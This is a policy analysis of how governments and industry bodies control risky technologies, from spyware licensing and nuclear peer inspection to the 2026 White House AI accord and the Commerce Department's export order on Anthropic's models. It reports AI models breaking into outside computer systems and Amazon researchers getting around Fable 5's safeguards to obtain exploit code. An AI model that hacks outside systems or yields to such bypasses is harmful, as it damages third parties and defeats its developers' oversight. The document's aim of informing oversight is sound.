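Israel has screened buyers closely when its own interests were at stake. Press investigations in 2022 reported that Israel refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, and stopped Estonia from using it on Russian phones, because it did not want to anger Russia. NSO built Pegasus so that foreign customers could not target American phone numbers. Licensing can therefore control who gets spyware and even whom buyers can target with it.

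The record is much worse where the likely victims were the buyer's own citizens. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel approved Pegasus sales to Poland, Hungary and India as their governments drew closer to Israel. Those governments had other reasons to seek good relations, so the timing does not prove a bargain. In a more troubling case, NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then restored its service within months. When the export licence expired in 2020, Israel's Defence Ministry declined to renew it. Bergman and Mazzetti report that the Saudi crown prince then phoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who had the ministry reverse its decision. Netanyahu's office denied offering spyware in exchange for political favours.

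A state that gains diplomatically from these sales is therefore a poor judge of how the buyer will treat its own people. The Greek licence for Madagascar shows that the problem extends beyond Israel. *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, also examines how states help the trade by tying it to their defence industries and training its workforce. Stricter licensing in one country may also send buyers elsewhere. Dilian ran Intellexa from Cyprus and Greece, largely beyond the reach of Israeli regulators.

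Pressure from a more powerful ally seems to have worked better than the licensing state's own review, since Israel shortened its list only weeks after the American blacklisting. But such pressure depends on the ally's politics, and by 2026 the United States was using commercial spyware and had lifted some of its own sanctions. A more reliable safeguard would be to make vendors log every target in records that neither they nor the customer could alter, and let an independent auditor read them. Regulators could then discover a case like Poland's within months. Intelligence agencies would strongly resist showing outsiders whom they are watching, and a vendor that offered such a system would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

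## Industry bodies that police their own members

Spyware vendors rarely expose one another, but in some industries competitors inspect each other's work. American nuclear operators began doing this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) soon after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and their plants have become far more reliable. Chemical companies that adopted a common code with weaker checks did not cut their pollution any faster than other companies. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for outside auditors but has no penalties.

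### When rivals police one another

Companies are most willing to police each other when they expect to suffer for a competitor's mistakes. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the example of airlines, which all lose passengers if the public stops trusting one of them. Self-policing also appeals to governments that struggle to hire enough experts because they can't match private salaries.

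A shared reputation is not enough, however. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems. The worst companies may join to improve their image, members may make less effort once they have joined, and companies that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation improves. To deal with these problems, an industry body has to be able to monitor its members and punish those that break the rules.

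The oil spill commission also warned against replacing government oversight with self-policing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices.

### Inspections by other operators

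The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission had called on the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) records that every company with legal authority to operate or build a nuclear power plant in the United States has been a member since the beginning. Executives from the member companies sit on INPO's board, and the companies' dues pay for almost all of its budget, which in 2007 was $81.6 million, or about $785,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors.

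INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of around 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and takes a week or two to write and review its report. On site, inspectors examine maintenance, training and management, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. They judge the plant by standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often go beyond federal rules.

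At a final meeting, the inspectors privately give the company's chief executive a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). INPO's president has also read out the ratings at a closed annual meeting of all the members' chief executives, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers who understand what it means.

The public does not see INPO's ratings. Members agree to keep its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that INPO had given it. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether INPO is too lenient.

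INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems. As of 2007 it had never done so, but a suspended company could have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, uses INPO's reports to decide whether to keep insuring a plant. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The operators also pay into a joint fund for accident victims under the Price–Anderson Act, so a disaster at one plant would cost all of them money.

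### The pressure on Peach Bottom's owner

The hardest early test for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave it the lowest rating, 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The plant kept running throughout this period, and its rating improved to 4 in late 1986.

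On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Contract engineers from General Electric had reported them to the regulator after failing to get the utility's managers to act. During the utility's investigation, witnesses said that operators had played video games and that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-policing body, had criticised the operators' conduct for years but had not known how bad it was.

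In August 1987 Pate went over the managers' heads and briefed a committee of the company's board. In September INPO's inspectors again gave the plant a 5. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee's chairman that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He listed 31 events in order and blamed senior management for a culture that played down problems. He expected little from a reorganisation that left the same managers in charge, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

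INPO knew that the plant was badly run more than two years before the NRC closed it, but its private warnings to the chief executive had not led to a fix. INPO's later appeal to the company's board seems to have worked much better, though by then the NRC's shutdown order was costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

### Why emergency shutdowns fell

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO had influence because executives believed, after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. They therefore accepted criticism from their peers that they would have resented from an official. INPO also gave them a shared idea of what a responsible operator does. But Rees thought peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed INPO and could close a plant whose owner ignored it.

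The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven.

These figures come from INPO itself, and other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules and inspections after 1979. Operators gained experience with their reactors and had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors ran about 10 percent better after electricity markets opened to competition and a few companies bought up many of the plants. Those changes can't account for the earlier gains, because shutdowns had already fallen a long way by the late 1990s. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* also credits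 industry leaders and front-line supervisors. Even INPO's Jeff Place, in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), said that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because every American operator joined INPO at the start, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO very likely helped, since its inspectors spread good practice quickly from plant to plant, but how much it helped is unknown.

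INPO also missed one of the industry's worst near-accidents. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was still holding in the cooling water. The damage had built up over years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. The NRC had let the company put off a safety inspection until February 2002 so the plant could keep running. INPO later blamed a weak safety culture in which managers had put production ahead of unexplained warning signs. It started special visits to look for this kind of corrosion and published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

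### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a common safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, the next year, and the industry's main American trade association adopted it by 1989. Nash found that such codes appear in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

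The American association required its members to sign up to its code, but in the 1990s it relied mainly on their own reports of their progress. It could expel a company that broke the code but apparently never did. Instead, executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings, and the oil spill commission cites research that attributes the programme's success to this informal pressure.

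Studies of pollution cast doubt on that success. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the government's register of toxic emissions, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Once the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industries find it hard to maintain effective self-regulation without explicit penalties.

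Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found a worse outcome in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for the possibility that dirtier companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the whole sample, so members were roughly four years behind. The correction may be imperfect, but neither study found evidence that membership made plants cleaner.

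A companion paper by the same two researchers found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. This fits the idea that companies police the failures that hurt all of them. An explosion at one plant makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a plant that slowly releases too much toxic gas attracts little attention.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm an accident at a member company did to the rest of the industry. This helped shareholders, but it may have weakened the companies' main reason for watching one another.

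The industry answered King and Lenox by pointing to changes made since their data ended. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outside verifiers would check a new security programme. The changes may have helped, because in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King described newer research in which members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

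### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes advice on topics such as safety testing and helps fund outside research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards, attempts to misuse or attack models, and newly discovered abilities that could be dangerous.

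An industry body through which AI companies share safety flaws could be quite useful. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, the same trick may well work on a competitor's model. Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tell one another about equipment faults before those faults cause accidents at other plants.

But the Forum does not inspect its members or rate their safety. A company decides for itself what to report, and the Forum cannot fine it, stop it from releasing a model or cut off its insurance. A company that left would lose access to some information and suffer some embarrassment. The Forum therefore does some of INPO's information sharing but none of its policing. In this respect it is weaker than even the gene synthesis consortium, which admits only companies that have shown they can screen orders.

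### The White House Accord

By September 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside computer systems. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX), along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks each company to set up:

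- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

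The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Their commitments are voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

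The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement on auditors by signing a contract with one.

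### How the AI bodies compare with INPO

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the main chemical trade association | Several leading AI developers | Six AI companies |
| Who checks them | INPO staff and other operators' employees | Mostly the members themselves | Nobody | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
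| Who hears the result | The company, the other chief executives and the insurer | Mainly the trade association | No result to report | The company's board |
| Penalty | Suspension, with possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, apparently never used | None of any weight | None |

The auditors make the accord stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s. Reports to the board could also matter a great deal, since Pate got results at Philadelphia Electric by going to its board. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reported to the board could have made such warnings harder to ignore.

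Each AI company picks and pays its own auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a client. All the nuclear operators fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so no single plant can replace its inspectors with more lenient ones. INPO also judges every plant by the same standards. The AI companies have so far promised minimum internal standards, which could differ between companies until they agree on common ones. And unless they share their auditors' findings, no chief executive will have to face competitors as they hear that the company came last.

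The accord's limited coverage is another weakness. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer. An American company needs an NRC licence and, in practice, INPO membership to run a reactor, but a new AI company can train a frontier model without a federal licence or its rivals' approval.

AI companies may also suffer less from one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, utilities largely stopped ordering reactors from any manufacturer. If one company's AI model causes harm, many customers can switch to a competitor's, which gives the competitor less reason to prevent the harm. But a large enough disaster would probably lead to strict rules for every company, and the companies must know this. So far their incidents have led to an accord that is much lighter than most regulation.

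The government could still put pressure on companies that ignore the accord. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But without a predictable penalty, the force of such a warning depends on how officials feel at the time.

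Expecting the accord to match INPO within months would be unfair. INPO took a few years to establish its inspections, began rating plants only after 1983, and did not force a confrontation with Philadelphia Electric until eight years after its founding. But reactors changed slowly over those years, while AI companies now release major new models every few months.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a good motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

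On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said publicly that day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, but do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

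The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is thin evidence of one. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. A company that loses an antitrust suit of this kind may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and with millions of subscribers the total could be very large.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. They may both be right, because the antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Telling a rival about a security flaw does not reduce what either company sells, and in 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Hiring auditors is similarly low-risk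 as long as each company still decides what to release. Agreeing on how fast to develop models, or on the capability limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November, would restrict competition much more directly.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a possible exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify the federal government's position, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, already helps lead the task force. But guidance would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

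The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and companies that keep to its terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Attorney General must first find that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same purpose, which would be harder to show for an agreement to slow development than for one to share safety tests.

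INPO had an easier time because most electric utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies. After some electricity markets opened to competition, its members went on sharing safety data but kept information about costs and power sales private. AI companies would find it harder to separate safety data from commercial secrets, because an inspector who wants to know why a model misbehaves may need to see how the company trained it, and that information would be very valuable to competitors.

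## Government control over the release of frontier AI models

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 already knew that the government could take their products off the market overnight. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used an export order to block foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. In August officials finished a framework for reviewing new models. They call it voluntary and have not published it. Three bills in Congress would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models.

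### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. It finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked most hacking work. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

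| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick orders Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national uses either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
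| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving access to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

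In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

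Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique produced nothing dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if a narrow gap in a model's safeguards were reason enough to recall it. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the code that exploited the flaw.

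Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. If it is right, the order did not deny anyone the abilities that Amazon had demonstrated. The government could still have reasonably feared that a better technique would unlock the rest of Fable 5's hacking ability, which is the same as Mythos 5's. That fear would justify acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why the order covered people in allied countries as well as in China and Russia.

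The exemption of 26 June let the listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and quick warnings about ways around its safeguards. Bove (2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, the only public explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

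Some observers suspected that the export order was really a response to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. No direct evidence links the dispute to the order. But officials had not published any criteria for restricting a model, so Anthropic could not show that they had treated it differently from its competitors.

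### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A deemed export happens only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national. The order was therefore lawful only if the rules covered Fable 5 and a person who typed a question and got an answer had received the model.

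A model's weights would probably count as technology, so the order was easiest to defend as it applied to Anthropic engineers from other countries who work directly with the weights. An ordinary customer never sees the weights or the model's code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under a 2016 rule, a technology has not been released to someone who could only in theory get access to it.

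In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told cloud computing companies that a foreign customer can run software on an American company's computers without an export taking place, as long as no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the department still has them on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the department control such access, which suggests that many lawmakers think it lacks the power now.

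The government's best argument rests on distillation. A foreign laboratory with hosted access can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, copying some of the original model's ability without holding the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can transfer the technology, officials can argue that selling those answers releases the technology.

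The rules on ordinary software count against this argument. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of slow and imperfect copying doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating a model's answer as technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled product. This might work for an order about particular outputs, such as working attack code. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no such outputs. The critics have the better case under the existing rules, at least for ordinary customers. The practical argument for controlling hosted access is much stronger than the legal one, since a hacker who can use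 a model doesn't need to own it. But that is a reason for Congress to change the law.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in named countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person in every country. Is-informed letters usually restrict sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which cites the letters on chipmaking equipment for China.

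Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that an is-informed letter does not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments that a licence application gets (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had not done the technical assessment itself, and Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

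The customer who sued, Legion Legaltech, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review, so a plaintiff has to make a broad claim like this or rely on the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with little to block. The department can therefore still threaten another company with the same power, which may matter more than whether a court would uphold it.

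### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on the review of new models ten days before Lutnick's letter. Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do the following:

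- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days. The administration had reportedly considered 90 days but shortened the period after companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

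Trump also stated in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This leaves officials' powers under other laws unchanged, including any power to require licences, so Lutnick could use export law against Anthropic without breaking the order.

The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer could hand over its model, wait 30 days and fix every problem officials raised, and still have no guarantee that the government would allow the release. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the benchmarks may never become public because they are classified. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but they don't have to.

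Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order set up much of what a workable system needs but did not make it compulsory. A statute could address both criticisms by requiring developers to take part and limiting what officials may demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the test covers too little, or the review is too short to find the risks.

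### The framework that nobody has published

Officials finished the framework in early August. The White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios reports that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and does not restrict open models after their release. A Chinese company that publishes its weights therefore has little reason to take part. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

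Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. These are the main decisions in a licensing system, and Congress has not authorised one.

The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June the company released them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the list of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the administration permitted a broad launch, according to Conner.

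OpenAI could legally have refused, and it waited less than two weeks. But Anthropic's models were still under the export order when OpenAI agreed. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The government's request to satellite companies during the war with Iran worked similarly, except that those companies could lose contracts, whereas an AI company could lose its foreign customers.

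Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect, because a company that lost out could not compare its treatment with a published rule. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a rival's.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

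Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an operator licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A company would at least know it needed permission, and the government would have to find a problem before release instead of recalling a model that customers already depend on.

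The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with bipartisan sponsors, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version covered anyone who had started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the government would license outside organisations to check them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even one the company used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains.

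The July text defined acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The principle is clear but hard to apply, because a developer can promise very large benefits, such as new medicines, and nobody can reliably estimate a small chance of catastrophe. The nuclear regulator's test also leaves a lot to judgement, but it considers only whether a plant is safe enough, so higher profits don't justify a more dangerous reactor.

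The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. The government could also limit how fast the models' abilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for a company to release several new models.

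Courts can normally review a federal agency's final decisions, so a developer could probably sue over a refusal under any of the three bills. But a lawsuit might last longer than the model would stay on sale, so an appeal would have to be decided within weeks to be useful. Conner also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions and the government to disclose any it imposes.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. A spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is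 today. That would be inconsistent with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

None of the federal proposals is law, and any bill still pending will lapse with this Congress in early January.

### California's reports and China's draft list

California's SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports but not permission to release a model. The company decides how to manage the risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, since companies have most of the technical knowledge and governments can check what they report. New York and Illinois have passed laws that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

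Ziosi and colleagues list important choices that California still had to make a year after the law passed: which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety plans have to be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first. They also want the state to become better at evaluating models. Otherwise, only a company's own employees may be able to judge its safety plan, which would limit the plan's usefulness.

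On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

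China wants to control where the model goes, while Lutnick tried to control who could use a model that stayed on American companies' computers. The Chinese draft avoids the legal problem of treating an answer as an export, and companies can read the list and comment on it before it becomes final. But it would do little to stop a foreign hacker from using a Chinese model, because the easiest ways to use one are through hosted access and published weights.

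### Compared with a published operator licence

The satellite licence is a useful standard for judging these measures because its requirements and deadline are public. If the government refuses a licence, the company can get a hearing and then go to court.

| Measure | Who decides | When | On what evidence | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite licence | Commerce Department, with conditions from other departments | Within 120 days of applying | Documents that the rules list | A hearing, then the courts |
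| June export order | Commerce Secretary | Three days after release | Amazon's report and unpublished government assessments | Negotiation, or a suit over the department's powers |
| Order 14409 | NSA director, on which models are covered | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | A classified hacking test | No enforceable rights |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator | When a model appears dangerous | Company reports and outside checks | Probably the courts |
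| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Before release | Evaluations of the model | Probably the courts |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce regulator | During development and afterwards | Evaluators inside the company | Probably the courts |
| SB 53 | The company; the state can fine it | Mostly after the fact | Published plans and incident reports | The courts |

The export order did worst by this standard. Six days after it was issued, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria. With a published licence, Anthropic would have known most of the answers before it released the model.

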